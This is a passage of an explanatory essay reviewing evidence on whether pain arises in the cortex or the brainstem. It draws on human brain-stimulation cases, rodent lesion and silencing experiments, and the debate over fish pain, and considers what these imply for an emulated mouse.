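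### Electrical currents in the cortex

Surgeons can also stimulate an area to help find the tissue they need to spare. During his epilepsy operations, Penfield stimulated 82 points on the insula in 36 patients. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, most responses were either stomach sensations, such as nausea, or movements and bodily sensations such as tingling, numbness and warmth.

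The same review describes a much larger series that Laure Mazzola and colleagues published in 2012. Of 4,160 stimulations of the cortex in 164 patients, only 60 caused pain, or about one in seventy. The main exception is the rear part of the insula and the neighbouring operculum, where stimulation sometimes hurts and painful seizures can begin.

Seizures are a natural version of the same test because they cause intense activity in an area of cortex. Devor notes that they almost never begin with pain, which is part of the argument for the wider theory in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*.

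For most areas of the cortex, these results make it unlikely that strong activity in that area alone is enough for pain. They are less useful for deciding whether the cortex is necessary, because pain may need several areas to be active together. The cortex is also sampled unevenly, because surgeons place electrodes where they expect to find the source of a patient's seizures.

### Electrical currents in the midbrain

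Stimulating the midbrain can cause intense distress. Del-Ben and Graeff (2009), in *Panic Disorder*, review reports from patients who were awake while surgeons stimulated the periaqueductal gray, a part of the midbrain. The patients described terror, a feeling that they were about to die and an urge to flee. Their hearts pounded, and they either stopped breathing or breathed too fast.

The neurosurgeon Blaine Nashold and his colleagues published many of these observations in 1969. *Stimulation of the Midbrain Periaqueductal Gray Modulates Preinspiratory Neurons* summarises what they found at different sites. *Evidence That the Periaqueductal Gray Matter Mediates the Facilitation of Panic-Like Reactions* quotes what a patient of the Japanese neurosurgeon Keiichi Amano said during stimulation: "somebody is now chasing me, I'm trying to escape from him".

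Surgeons also stimulate this region to relieve chronic pain. *Subcortical electrical stimulation for control of intractable pain in humans* (1986) reports the largest series in the table below, with patients followed for 2 to 14 years. Klaassen, de Voogd and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent case in *Stimulation of the human periaqueductal gray induces threat bradycardia*.

| Site of stimulation | Patients | What they reported |
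|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray, upper part of its sides | Nashold's patients | Choking and fear |
| Periaqueductal gray, middle and lower parts of its sides | Nashold's patients | Strong emotions, including aggression |
| Periaqueductal gray | One patient of Amano's | Being chased |
| Periaqueductal gray, upper part | Two of 15 people with electrodes for chronic pain | Nausea, sweating and anxiety |
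| Periaqueductal gray | 65 people with chronic pain | Successful pain control in 50 |
| Periaqueductal gray, upper part | One man with chronic pain | Pleasant warmth in the painful arm |
| Substantia nigra | One woman with Parkinson's disease | Despair and hopelessness, but no pain |

When doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain of a woman with Parkinson's disease, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. They switched off the current, and her despair lifted within 90 seconds. She was soon laughing and joking with the examiner. A change in the midbrain can therefore quickly turn severe distress on and off in someone whose cortex is working.

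Few of these patients reported pain. Most described fear, breathlessness or despair, although *Evidence That the Periaqueductal Gray Matter Mediates the Facilitation of Panic-Like Reactions* also mentions chest pain. If the midbrain has similar effects in an emulated mouse, blocking the pain of a burn may not prevent the mouse from suffering.

Stimulating the periaqueductal gray, a small region, can cause terror in some people and relieve pain in others. It contains several columns of cells with different functions, which may explain the different effects. Sims-Williams, Matthews and colleagues (2017) found that stimulation there causes the brain to release its own opioids, which could explain some of the relief (*Deep brain stimulation of the periaqueductal gray releases endogenous opioids in humans*).

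The exact site of stimulation is also often uncertain. *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation* notes that researchers who examined a few patients' brains after death found that electrodes meant for the periaqueductal gray had sometimes ended up in the tissue just above it, and that electrodes meant for that tissue had sometimes ended up in the periaqueductal gray. A team working on an emulation could select particular cells much more precisely than a surgeon can, but it could not learn from the human studies which cells to choose.

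### A defensive response without reported fear

Klaassen and colleagues studied a 53-year-old man who had lived with severe pain since a motorcycle accident at 25. Surgeons had put an electrode in his periaqueductal gray to treat the pain. The researchers showed him two faces and told him he might get an electric shock while looking at one but never while looking at the other. People's hearts tend to slow when they expect a threat, as part of the same response that makes an animal freeze.

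His heart slowed significantly more for the threatening face than for the safe one when the electrode was on, compared with when it was off. In a separate session, stimulating a point on the border of the periaqueductal gray had no significant effect. His ratings of fear and anxiety stayed low throughout, so stimulating the midbrain had apparently strengthened a defensive response without making him feel more afraid.

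This is weak support for the view that the midbrain can organise defence without producing feeling. The man rated his fear just before the task and filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after it, so these measures could have missed a brief fear while he looked at the threatening face. The current was also weak enough to use as a treatment, and the shocks were uncomfortable rather than painful. The result is more useful as a warning that a team could be misled if it judged an emulated mouse's distress from its heart rate.

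### The cortex was still working

Every patient in the stimulation studies had a working cortex, so their reports do not show that the midbrain can produce distress on its own. The periaqueductal gray sends signals to the thalamus and hypothalamus, and through them it can influence the cortex. The current might have produced terror in the midbrain itself, or the terror might have arisen only when the resulting activity reached the cortex.

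Even if the terror arose in the midbrain, the patient would need the cortex to put it into words. Anyone who can describe a feeling has enough cortex to speak, and that cortex might also have helped to produce the feeling. None of these patients had lost the ability to feel pain through cortical damage, so none meets the test that Michel said would change his mind.

Results from stimulating the thalamus suggest that the rest of the brain shapes what patients feel. When surgeons treating people for tremor stimulated the area behind the thalamus's main relay for touch, one patient with panic disorder felt chest pain almost identical to that of his panic attacks. In this group, stimulation caused strongly unpleasant pain only in people who had previously had such pain without stimulation. The current may have reactivated a pattern left by earlier pain, perhaps in areas well beyond the electrode.

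There is also direct evidence that injury signals reach the human midbrain. In *Medial part of the reticular formation of the brainstem*, Amano, Kawamura and colleagues (1988) recorded from single neurons next to the periaqueductal gray during operations for severe pain. The neurons responded to pinpricks on either side of the body, which suggests that they signal injury but not its precise location. Amano and colleagues report that destroying tissue at this site relieved pain in many patients, but the relief could have come from interrupting signals on their way to the cortex.

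Most of the neurons responded slowly, many after about half a second and some after more than a second. That is long enough for a signal to reach the cortex and return. In cats, Amano and colleagues found that 57% of the neurons at the matching site also responded to stimulation of the secondary somatosensory cortex. Some of the activity recorded in the human midbrain may therefore have depended on the cortex.

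### When both hemispheres are badly damaged

The strongest human evidence for the cortical view comes from adults with massive damage to the cortex on both sides, who typically enter a vegetative state. Some groan or grimace when hurt, and doctors usually treat these reactions as reflexes. If the brainstem could produce felt distress by itself, we might expect at least some of these patients to behave more like the children with hydranencephaly.

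Merker replies that the same damage also disrupts brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex. The brainstem may survive but stop working properly, as the midbrain did in Sprague's cats.

The injuries that cause a vegetative state are also rarely confined to the cortex. A heart attack that starves the brain of oxygen can damage the thalamus too. Karen Ann Quinlan spent ten years in a vegetative state. Hannah Kinney and colleagues examined her brain after her death and found the worst damage in the thalamus rather than the cortex. Her case is therefore poor evidence of what losing only the cortex does.

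A conscious person can appear unconscious, so a lack of visible awareness does not prove that a patient feels nothing. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state and asked her to imagine playing tennis. Her brain responded much as a healthy person's would. She must have had a good deal of working cortex, so her case does not support the brainstem view.

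Merker's reply is plausible, but if he can attribute any loss of awareness after cortical damage to a disrupted brainstem, such patients cannot count as evidence against his theory. He also needs to explain why the disruption lasts. Decorticate rats regain many basic abilities within hours, but people can remain in a vegetative state for years. Perhaps the human brainstem depends more heavily on the cortex than a rat's does, in which case his theory could still hold for rats but would be weaker for adult humans.

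Penfield and Jasper's patients stayed conscious throughout their operations, and Penfield and Jasper noted that even removing an entire hemisphere does not take away consciousness. Losing much of the cortex on one side therefore doesn't disrupt the brainstem enough to disable it, even at first. But these patients still had the other hemisphere, which may have kept the brainstem working or may have been producing their consciousness itself.

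## Silencing chosen circuits in intact rodents

Researchers can switch off a chosen group of neurons in an otherwise normal adult rodent, expose the animal to something painful, and see which of its reactions change. A team with an emulated mouse would do much the same, so these experiments are the closest guide to what it would find. Human cases give researchers less choice, because a stroke or infection destroys whatever tissue it reaches and surgeons stimulate only the areas that a patient's treatment requires. The main difficulty with mice is that they can't rate their pain as Roger did, so researchers need some behaviour that reveals how unpleasant the pain is.

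### Conditioned place avoidance

A rat can pull its paw away from heat without using its brain, so withdrawal is poor evidence that the heat felt bad. A better test is conditioned place avoidance, which uses a box with two compartments that the rat can easily tell apart. The rat first explores the box freely while researchers record how long it spends on each side. They then inject formalin into its paw and confine it to one side, and on another day they confine it to the other side without formalin. Finally, they let it explore freely again. If it now avoids the side where its paw hurt, they conclude that the pain was unpleasant.

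The rat gets no injection before the final test, so a reflex to formalin cannot explain its choice. The review *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* describes experiments in which the painkiller clonidine suppressed place avoidance at doses that did not reduce the animals' immediate nociceptive reactions.

Researchers can also reverse the procedure by giving an injured animal a painkiller on one side of the box. If the animal is in lasting pain, it should come to prefer that side. Gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, works well in this test because uninjured mice show no preference for it.

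Both versions depend on memory. An animal might suffer badly but not remember where, and the treatment would seem to have worked. Roger, with his severe amnesia, might well have failed a test like this. A team that silences an area and finds no avoidance therefore needs separate evidence that the animal can still learn.

### Destroying part of the cingulate cortex

In 2001 Joshua Johansen, Howard Fields and Barton Manning destroyed the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex in rats and gave them this test with formalin. The rats reacted to the injection as usual but did not later avoid the place where they had received it. They still learned to avoid a place where they had received a drug that makes rats feel bad without injuring them, so the damage had not simply stopped them from learning about places. Rats with damage further back in the anterior cingulate cortex still avoided the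 place where they had received formalin.

*Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* reports a similar experiment. Rats that had sham surgery spent 305 seconds on the formalin side before training and 184 seconds afterwards. Rats with cingulate damage spent 316 seconds before and 365 seconds afterwards, not a significant change.

*GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* (Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in mice. Seven normal mice cut their time on the formalin side by an average of 103 seconds, while five with damage to the front of the anterior cingulate cortex increased theirs by 16 seconds. The damage did not change how quickly mice withdrew from heat, how long they licked a paw injected with formalin, or how sensitive to touch they became after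 a nerve injury.

Animals need days to recover from this surgery, and their brains may adapt in the meantime. Jarrin, Pandit and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortical Glutamatergic Neurons in Pain-Related Aversion Learning*, avoided this problem by using light to silence excitatory neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats. This abolished place avoidance but left the immediate reactions to formalin unchanged. This method is the best match for what an emulation team would do, because the neurons stop working at once, before the brain can adapt.

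The results are different for electric shocks. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* describes an experiment in which cingulate damage did not impair rats' long-term avoidance of a foot shock. It also cites a study in which such damage prevented rats from avoiding a place paired with formalin but not one paired with shock. In an older experiment, Vaccarino and Melzack numbed a bundle of fibres that serves this area, which reduced the rats' reactions to formalin but not to shock. The area may therefore matter more for lasting pain than for brief pain. The distinction isn't absolute, since Juarez-Salinas and colleagues cite work in which inhibiting the same area weakened rodents' learned fear of a foot shock.

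### Adding inhibitory cells

Juarez-Salinas and colleagues then tried to quieten the front of the anterior cingulate cortex without destroying it. They gave mice paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that damages nerves and leaves the paws painfully sensitive. A week after the last dose, they transplanted 50,000 immature inhibitory neurons from mouse embryos into the area. Only about 2% of the cells survived, but these formed working connections. When they activated transplanted cells in brain slices, they detected inhibition in 12 of the 19 host neurons they recorded from.

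The researchers tested the mice with gabapentin about a month later. Untreated mice had spent an extra 162 seconds on the side where they had received the drug, but mice with transplants spent only an extra 44 seconds there. Their paws remained just as sensitive to touch. This suggests that the transplants had relieved the unpleasantness of the lasting pain, leaving little for gabapentin to relieve.

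The relief disappeared in mice in which more than about 150 of the transplanted cells had migrated to the rear part of the anterior cingulate cortex. These mice preferred the gabapentin side again. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so they tested it by destroying the front part, the rear part or both in new groups of mice.

| Part of the anterior cingulate cortex destroyed | Mice | Change in time on the gabapentin side |
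|---|---|---|
| None (two control groups) | 17 and 6 | 87 and 98 seconds more |
| Front | 5 | 24 seconds less |
| Rear | 9 | 6 seconds less |
| Front and rear | 12 | 98 seconds more |

Destroying either part alone seemed to relieve the pain, but destroying both did not, so silencing more of a pain area does not necessarily relieve more pain. The mice with both parts destroyed still learned where they had received the drug, so the area is not necessary for that kind of learning. This answers the objection that the mice with single lesions were in pain but could not learn this.

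Juarez-Salinas and colleagues admit they have no simple explanation, but suggest that other regions that process unpleasantness, probably the amygdala and insula, take over when both parts are missing. This would explain why the larger injury brings no relief, but not why those regions don't take over when only one part is missing.

Researchers also disagree about what the two parts do. *Regional differences within the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2020) assigns them opposite roles in rats, with the rear part promoting the cries that continue after a shock and the front part helping to suppress them. If that is right, silencing the front part could make a shock more distressing. The place tests suggest that silencing it makes pain from formalin or nerve damage less distressing. The cries and the place tests are both meant to measure unpleasantness, so a team that relied on only one could reach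 the wrong conclusion.

### Imitating morphine in the cortex

Oswell, Rogers and colleagues (2025) targeted a smaller set of cells in *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. Morphine acts on cells that carry the mu-opioid receptor, including many neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex. Of the neurons there that became active during a painful stimulus, about 30% carried the receptor in uninjured mice and about 50% in mice with chronic pain.

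The researchers first tested whether morphine's effect depends on these cells. They used a low dose, 0.5 mg per kilogram, which reduces licking, guarding and escape but leaves simple withdrawal unchanged. On a hotplate at 50 °C, a normal mouse lifts its paw and starts licking it about one second later. Morphine lengthened this delay to about seven seconds. When the researchers deleted the opioid receptor from cingulate neurons only, morphine no longer lengthened the delay and did much less to reduce licking and guarding. In mice that lacked the receptor throughout the body, restoring it only in the anterior cingulate cortex made morphine work again.

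Next, the researchers imitated morphine by giving the cells an artificial receptor that inhibits them in the presence of a second, otherwise harmless drug. A synthetic stretch of DNA confined the receptor to cells that normally respond to morphine. In mice with chronic pain from a nerve injury, this treatment reproduced morphine's pain relief. Healthy mice did not become less sensitive to harmful stimuli, and they did not find the treatment rewarding.

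To measure the relief, Oswell and colleagues filmed mice from beneath a glass floor, with no person in the room to frighten them. Software tracked 20 points on the body and sorted the movements into six behaviours, such as walking, grooming and licking the injured paw. It then identified patterns in how the mice switched between these behaviours. One pattern became more common after an injection of formalin or capsaicin, and morphine reduced it more at higher doses. This method does not depend on memory, so it complements the place tests, which do.

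The two teams disagree about what licking means. Oswell and colleagues treat it as a sign that pain is unpleasant, because a mouse licks a sore paw to soothe it. Juarez-Salinas and colleagues count it as a sensory reaction, and in their experiment destroying the front of the anterior cingulate cortex did not reduce licking after formalin. If Oswell and colleagues are right, those mice may have suffered from the formalin even though they did not avoid the place later. But licking cannot purely measure unpleasantness that arises in the cortex, because decerebrate rats also show the usual reactions to formalin.

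The treatment also differs from switching the area off. Oswell and colleagues recorded from cingulate neurons for three weeks after a nerve injury and found that the injury had weakened the cells' response at the moment a mouse began to lick. Morphine lowered the background activity of some of these cells but restored their response to licking. Relief may therefore depend on restoring something like the area's normal pattern of activity. This could help explain why Roger, who had lost almost the whole area, still suffered intensely, although he was a human with a different kind of pain.

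### The spinal pathway into the brainstem

Other researchers have targeted the parabrachial nucleus and the spinal neurons that send signals to it. Barik and colleagues made uninjured mice behave as if in pain by using a drug to activate a small group of these spinal neurons on one side of the lower spinal cord. The activated neurons make the receptor for substance P. Within minutes, the mice began to lift, shake and lick the hind leg on that side, and they continued for over an hour. They even ignored a chemical on the neck that normally causes intense scratching.

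The spinal neurons send fibres to many parts of the brain, so this result does not show which region is responsible. Barik and colleagues therefore studied a tiny cluster of neurons at the top of the parabrachial nucleus, where the fibres were densest. The cluster responded strongly to a lasting pinch or a hotplate but not to a pinprick or a brief pulse of heat.

Activating the cluster alone made mice jumpy. They tried to escape from the test chamber and recoiled from a touch they would normally ignore, but they did not lick a paw. When the researchers put a clip on a paw, the mice shook that paw for almost twice as long as usual and kept licking it for many minutes after the clip came off. They withdrew from heat as quickly as usual. The cluster seems to control how strongly a mouse reacts to pain, while other cells supply the information about where it hurts.

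When tetanus toxin stopped the cluster's cells from passing on signals, the mice almost completely stopped shaking and licking in response to the clip or to an injection of the irritant in mustard oil. *Functional dissection of parabrachial substrates in processing nociceptive information* reports a similar split between responses. Killing or temporarily inhibiting parabrachial cells with the same receptor made mice tend a lasting injury less, but they still withdrew normally from harmful stimuli.

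Some parabrachial cells matter only once pain has become persistent. *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain*, published in July 2026, describes a group that barely responds to heat in healthy mice but responds strongly after inflammation or nerve injury. A team that tested an emulated mouse only with brief burns might never see these cells respond.

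### Neurons that hunger can quieten

In October 2025 *Nature* published a study by Nitsan Goldstein, Nicholas Betley and colleagues on parabrachial neurons that stay active during lasting pain. These neurons carry the Y1 receptor, which responds to the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y. The study grew out of the observation that hungry mice respond less to lasting pain. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reports that Goldstein later found that thirst and fear have similar effects.

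The researchers watched the neurons in living animals by imaging the calcium that enters a cell when it fires. The neurons responded to brief pain and fired steadily during lasting pain, sometimes even after the outward signs of pain had faded. According to *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior*, an earlier version of the study, the neurons' activity rose after an injury and predicted how the animals coped with it. When a mouse was hungry or in danger, other parts of the brain released neuropeptide Y onto these cells, which quietened them. The University of Pittsburgh, where some of the researchers work, describes this as a natural form of pain relief that lets an injured animal look for food or escape.

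NeuroBriefs (2026), a research news site, reports that blocking the neurons reduced chronic pain but left responses to short-term pain intact. When Barik and colleagues silenced their cluster, reactions to lasting stimuli also changed the most. A team working on an emulation could therefore make the emulated animal ignore a wound but still feel a fresh burn.

A hungry mouse that stops tending its paw might still be in pain but have something more urgent to do. The recordings make this less likely, because the change occurs in cells that carry the injury signal, not only in the mouse's behaviour. But the signal can also travel by other routes, and nobody knows how much of it must get through for an animal to suffer.

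### Relief does not show where pain is felt

The parabrachial experiments don't support the conclusion that pain arises in the brainstem, because silencing the parabrachial nucleus also stops its signals from reaching the forebrain. The cluster that Barik and colleagues silenced sends fibres to the hypothalamus and to the middle of the thalamus, which is well placed to pass signals on to the cortex. If pain arises in the cortex, silencing the cluster would cut off much of the input the cortex needs to produce it.

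The parabrachial nucleus is a large part of the route from the spinal cord to the brain. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* cites an estimate that in cats about 6,000 spinal neurons project to it, compared with 1,500 that project directly to the thalamus. A mouse whose parabrachial nucleus is silenced may therefore feel little pain on either theory, so its calm behaviour does not show which theory is true.

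*Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, describes a pathway from the parabrachial nucleus to the reticular formation, a network within the brainstem, that produces escape from harmful stimuli without help from higher regions. It also reports that Torres-Rodriguez and colleagues inactivated the parabrachial cells that project to the amygdala, which relieved the pain that follows an injury without changing normal sensitivity. Signals to the forebrain therefore seem to matter for lasting pain, but this result does not show that the cortex is involved, because the amygdala lies mostly beneath it.

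Silencing cingulate neurons usually abolishes later avoidance of formalin but leaves the immediate reactions alone. *Excitatory neurons in the lateral parabrachial nucleus mediate the interruptive effect* concludes, from inhibiting parabrachial neurons in mice, that these cells influence both the immediate reactions and later avoidance. This difference between the two sites is expected if the signal reaches the parabrachial nucleus first and then divides. It would be the same whether the cortex produces the unpleasantness or only uses it to learn which places to avoid.

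The cingulate experiments have a similar weakness. The cortex sends signals down to the brainstem, so silencing part of the cortex might relieve pain by changing brainstem activity. The relief probably doesn't come from blocking signals in the spinal cord, because withdrawal from heat and touch stays normal. But normal withdrawal doesn't rule out a change in the midbrain, where the unpleasantness would arise according to the brainstem theory.

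### Why losing less cortex can do more

Kolb and Whishaw's decorticate rats quickly learned to avoid the object that shocked them. This is surprising if damage to one area of the cortex stops rats from avoiding a source of pain, because removing the whole cortex should impair avoidance even more.

The experiments used different kinds of pain, which may be part of the answer. The decorticate rats avoided a shock, which rats with cingulate damage can often do too. The clearest losses after cingulate damage are with formalin, which Kolb and Whishaw did not use. The tasks also differed in difficulty, because keeping away from an object in plain view is easier than remembering which of two compartments was paired with a sore paw. If researchers gave decorticate rats the formalin test and the rats failed it, that would resolve much of the puzzle.

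Recovery time is another possible explanation, but a weaker one, because decorticate rats regain many basic abilities within hours, and rats with cingulate damage also have days to recover before their test.

Neither explanation accounts for the result in mice that lost both parts of the anterior cingulate cortex. They had the same nerve damage as the mice that lost one part, took the same test and had about the same time to recover, but the larger injury brought no relief. In the mice that lost one part, something in the remaining part must have been reducing the unpleasantness, or at least its effect on behaviour. The groups were small, one with only five mice, but the transplants produced the same pattern by a different method.

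### The Sprague effect

In Sprague's cats, damage to the superior colliculus on one side of the brain partly reversed the effects of losing the visual cortex on the other side. Cutting the fibres connecting the two colliculi had a similar effect.

The usual explanation is that the colliculus on the side without visual cortex loses the excitation the cortex normally supplies, while fibres crossing from the other side of the midbrain continue to inhibit it and keep it almost silent. A second injury that removes this inhibition would then let it work again. Later experiments traced much of the inhibition to the substantia nigra, whose fibres cross through the same bridge, rather than to the opposite colliculus.

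Stephen Lomber and Bertram Payne showed in 1996 that a second loss within the cortex can have the same effect. They cooled a visual area on one side of a cat's brain, which switches neurons off for as long as the tissue stays cold, and the cat ignored objects on the opposite side. When they also cooled the matching area on the other side, the cat began to respond to those objects again, too soon for new connections to have grown.

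Shiller applies this idea to pain, suggesting that losing the anterior cingulate cortex may let the frontal cortex override the midbrain until the rest of the cortex is lost too. The results of Juarez-Salinas and colleagues fit a version of this idea within the anterior cingulate cortex. Suppose its front and rear parts restrain each other, and either part suppresses aversion elsewhere in the brain when unrestrained. Losing one part would then free the other to suppress aversion, and losing both would let the aversion return. Juarez-Salinas and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but they found that neurons in the rear part connect to the inhibitory cells they had transplanted into the front, so a route for this kind of restraint could exist.

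The comparison needs caution because Sprague's cats had damage on one side, which left the two halves of the midbrain out of balance, whereas the cingulate injuries were on both sides. Turning towards an object is also much simpler than avoiding a place. Nobody has found fibres in the pain system equivalent to those that silenced the cats' colliculus.

The cortex might override the midbrain by quietening it, as the crossing fibres did in Sprague's cats. If pain arises in the midbrain, the animal would then suffer less. Or the cortex might take control of behaviour without suppressing the midbrain. In that case, a rat with a damaged cingulate cortex might still use the rest of its cortex to decide where to go, but lack the information that one compartment was bad. Its midbrain could be producing as much distress as before while the rat walked calmly back to the place where it had been hurt.

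### How to test for an override

Researchers could start by giving rats without a cortex both the formalin and shock versions of the place test. Such rats can navigate by landmarks, so they should be able to tell two well-marked compartments apart. If they avoid the formalin side while rats with only cingulate damage do not, the puzzle is real and needs an explanation like Shiller's. If they avoid only the shock side, the cortex is probably necessary for learning from lasting pain, though perhaps not for feeling it.

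Reversibly silencing the areas in the same rats would be a stronger test. Researchers could silence the front of the anterior cingulate cortex during training, confirm that avoidance disappears, and then repeat the training in a new box with the rest of the frontal cortex silenced too. Shiller's idea predicts that avoidance will return. If silencing each extra area only weakens avoidance further, his explanation is probably wrong. Researchers would also have to silence the same areas during the final test in some rats but not others, because a rat might learn that a place is bad but need its cortex to act on that knowledge.

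Recording from the midbrain during these experiments would help separate the two kinds of override. Researchers could silence only the cingulate cortex and compare the periaqueductal gray's response to formalin with that of a normal rat. A weaker response would suggest that the remaining cortex was suppressing the midbrain. A normal response in a rat that no longer avoided the place would be more worrying, because on the brainstem theory that rat would still be suffering.

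## The dispute over pain in fish

No fish has a layered cortex, so if fish feel pain, pain does not require one. Silencing one part of a mouse's cortex cannot show this, because the rest keeps working.

Key, a neuroscientist at the University of Queensland, argued in 2016 that fish feel no pain. His article drew more than forty commentaries and replies in the journal *Animal Sentience*, and most commentators disagreed with him.

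### Key's argument

Key starts from functions that depend on the same structures in all vertebrates. Smell depends on small clusters of nerve endings in the olfactory bulbs, in fish as in people. Turning towards something depends on the layered roof of the midbrain, which anatomists call the optic tectum in fish and the superior colliculus in mammals. Swimming and walking depend on circuits in the spinal cord that generate a rhythm. If structure is such a good guide to function, we can work out which structures human pain requires and then look for them in fish. The argument runs as follows:

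1. The structure of a neural circuit determines what it can do, so a given function needs the same kind of circuit in every vertebrate.
2. In people, feeling pain depends on particular structures in the cortex.
3. Fish have neither these structures nor anything that works in the same way.
4. Therefore, fish do not feel pain.

The structures in the second premise include separate areas for different senses, maps of the body, layers and columns of cells, and long connections between areas. Key thinks they amplify the signal from an injury, so that activity continues after the stimulus has stopped, and spread it widely enough for the brain to combine it with other information. This spreading resembles the broadcasting in global workspace theory, so anyone who doubts that theory has some reason to doubt the premise.

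### Which premise each reply attacks

Seth (2016), in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out*, rejects the first premise. If non-mammals are conscious, their consciousness may depend on different mechanisms, so knowing how human pain works would not tell us what a fish needs to feel pain.

Damasio and Damasio reject the second premise, arguing that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex. Roger's case gives them some support, although he kept his somatosensory cortex.

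Sneddon and Leach accuse Key of applying the first premise inconsistently, because he does not deny that birds feel pain even though their brains also look very different from ours. They add that he accepts certain kinds of evidence for pain in mammals but discounts the same kinds in fish.

*Why babies do not feel pain* (Segner, 2016) gives an example of the first premise misleading doctors. Scientists once argued that newborns could not feel pain because their nervous systems were immature and their nerve fibres lacked insulation. Later work with better methods suggested that babies can feel pain from at least 35 to 37 weeks of gestation. This error is a good reason for caution, but it does not refute Key, because newborns have a cortex and the error was about how developed the cortex needed to be.

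### Key's rejoinder

In *Going beyond just-so stories*, Key (2016) answers that he never said pain requires a human cortex. The features he lists are necessary for pain in vertebrates but may not be sufficient, and birds seem to have some of them in another form. For example, a songbird's forebrain processes sound in stages much like those in a mammal's auditory cortex.

This answer meets the objection about birds but makes the case against pain in fish less secure. Anatomists used to misclassify large parts of the bird forebrain, and they noticed its resemblance to a cortex only after studying its connections closely. The fish forebrain might also have a resemblance they haven't noticed. Key thinks this unlikely, because visual signals seem to spread diffusely through the upper forebrain of a fish instead of going to separate, mapped areas. His third premise therefore depends on how well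 researchers understand the fish brain, as well as on whether it has layers.

Key also complains that his critics treat the brainstem as a "black box". One of them had compared the cortex and other brain regions to jet engines and propellers, which can both make a plane fly. Key asks where the propeller is in the brainstem and how it works. The question is reasonable, but he can't fully answer the same question about the cortex. He can describe circuits that amplify and share a signal, but nobody can explain why activity in those circuits should hurt. The complaint is less fair to Merker, who names specific brainstem structures and says what each contributes.

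The neuroscientist Georg Striedter pointed out that fish can swim without a forebrain, whereas damage to the motor cortex paralyses primates. Perhaps lower regions can likewise produce pain in fish but not in people. Key replies that the circuits for rhythmic movement are in the brainstem and spinal cord in both fish and primates, and that species differ in how strongly higher regions control them. A supporter of the brainstem theory could similarly argue that the brainstem produces pain in every vertebrate and that the cortex gained more control over it in mammals.

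Key adds that computer models of the brain can already perform tasks involving memory, vision and reasoning. If we assume that these models are not conscious, complex behaviour does not require consciousness. This is a fair warning against inferring consciousness from the behaviour of fish, but a team working on an emulated mouse could not make the same assumption, because one of its concerns is whether its model can feel.

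Part of the dispute is about the burden of proof. In *Falsifying the null hypothesis that "fish do not feel pain"*, Key (2016) treats the absence of pain as the starting assumption and says that a majority of commentaries cannot overturn it. Seth argues that we should allow for the possibility of suffering where doubt remains. These positions are compatible, because we can consider pain in fish unproven and still take precautions in case they feel it.

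### Acid in the lips of trout

Lynne Sneddon, one of the first scientists to find nociceptors in fish, published the best-known experiments in 2003. She and her colleagues recorded from nerves in the heads of rainbow trout and found 58 receptors, 22 of which they classified as nociceptors. They then injected other trout in the lips with dilute acetic acid, bee venom or harmless salt water.

The trout that received acid or venom beat their gill covers about 90 times a minute, compared with about 70 in the control fish and about 50 at rest. They took nearly three hours to start feeding again, while the control fish took about 80 minutes. Some rocked from side to side on the bottom of the tank, and the acid-injected fish rubbed their lips against the gravel and walls. In another experiment, morphine reduced the rocking, the rubbing and the rise in breathing rate.

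Newby and Stevens ran a similar test in 2008 and saw no rocking, rubbing or delay in feeding. Sneddon replied that they had used much stronger acid, which can destroy the nociceptors it is meant to excite, and had kept the fish in tanks where rocking was less likely. Her explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if an independent laboratory had reproduced her result using her original dose.

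Sceptics also point out that morphine can act in the spinal cord and brainstem, so it might weaken a trout's reactions without changing anything the trout feels. A related experiment is harder to explain this way. Trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects, but after an acid injection they swam close to a tower of Lego bricks. When they also received morphine, they avoided the tower again. The drug had made them more wary, so it was not simply sedating them or suppressing their reactions. The acid seems to have taken up attention that the trout would otherwise have given to a possible threat.

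### Zebrafish that seek out a painkiller

In 2012 Sneddon described an experiment in which zebrafish could choose between a barren chamber and a more interesting one. They preferred the interesting chamber, even after an injection of acid. She then dissolved lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, in the water of the barren chamber. Fish injected with acid now spent more time there, while fish injected with salt water stayed in the interesting chamber.

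This resembles the test in which injured mice come to prefer the side of a box where they received gabapentin. A fish that gives up something it likes for relief is doing more than reacting to acid. Lidocaine might also have made the fish drowsy, so that those that wandered into the barren chamber stayed there. But it should have had the same effect on the fish that received salt water, unless the acid made fish wander more.

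The main weakness is that Sneddon described the experiment only briefly, in a review of anaesthesia for fish, without the detail other researchers would need to judge or repeat it. Key's general objection also applies. Lidocaine stops nerve fibres from carrying signals, so the fish may have learned to stay where nociception was weaker, whether or not the nociception hurt.

### Shocks, hunger and company

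In 2006, Rebecca Dunlop, Sarah Millsopp and Peter Laming gave goldfish and trout electric shocks in one part of a tank, and both species learned to avoid it. Trout were more willing to tolerate a shock if doing so kept them near another trout. In 2008, Millsopp and Laming shocked goldfish where they fed. The fish made fewer attempts to feed as the shocks grew stronger, and more attempts the longer they had gone without food.

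Key regards avoidance in fish as a reflex that has become attached to a signal, and notes that even a rat's isolated spinal cord can learn to hold up a leg to prevent a shock. Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery made a similar point in a 2022 review. According to Faunalytics' summary, *Do Fish Feel Pain?*, they call a behaviour a "red herring" if it also occurs in plants, severed spinal cords, mammals without a forebrain or people who are unaware of the stimulus. They think some more demanding kinds of learning and memory would be better evidence, but they consider it wrong to withhold protection from fish until the question is settled.

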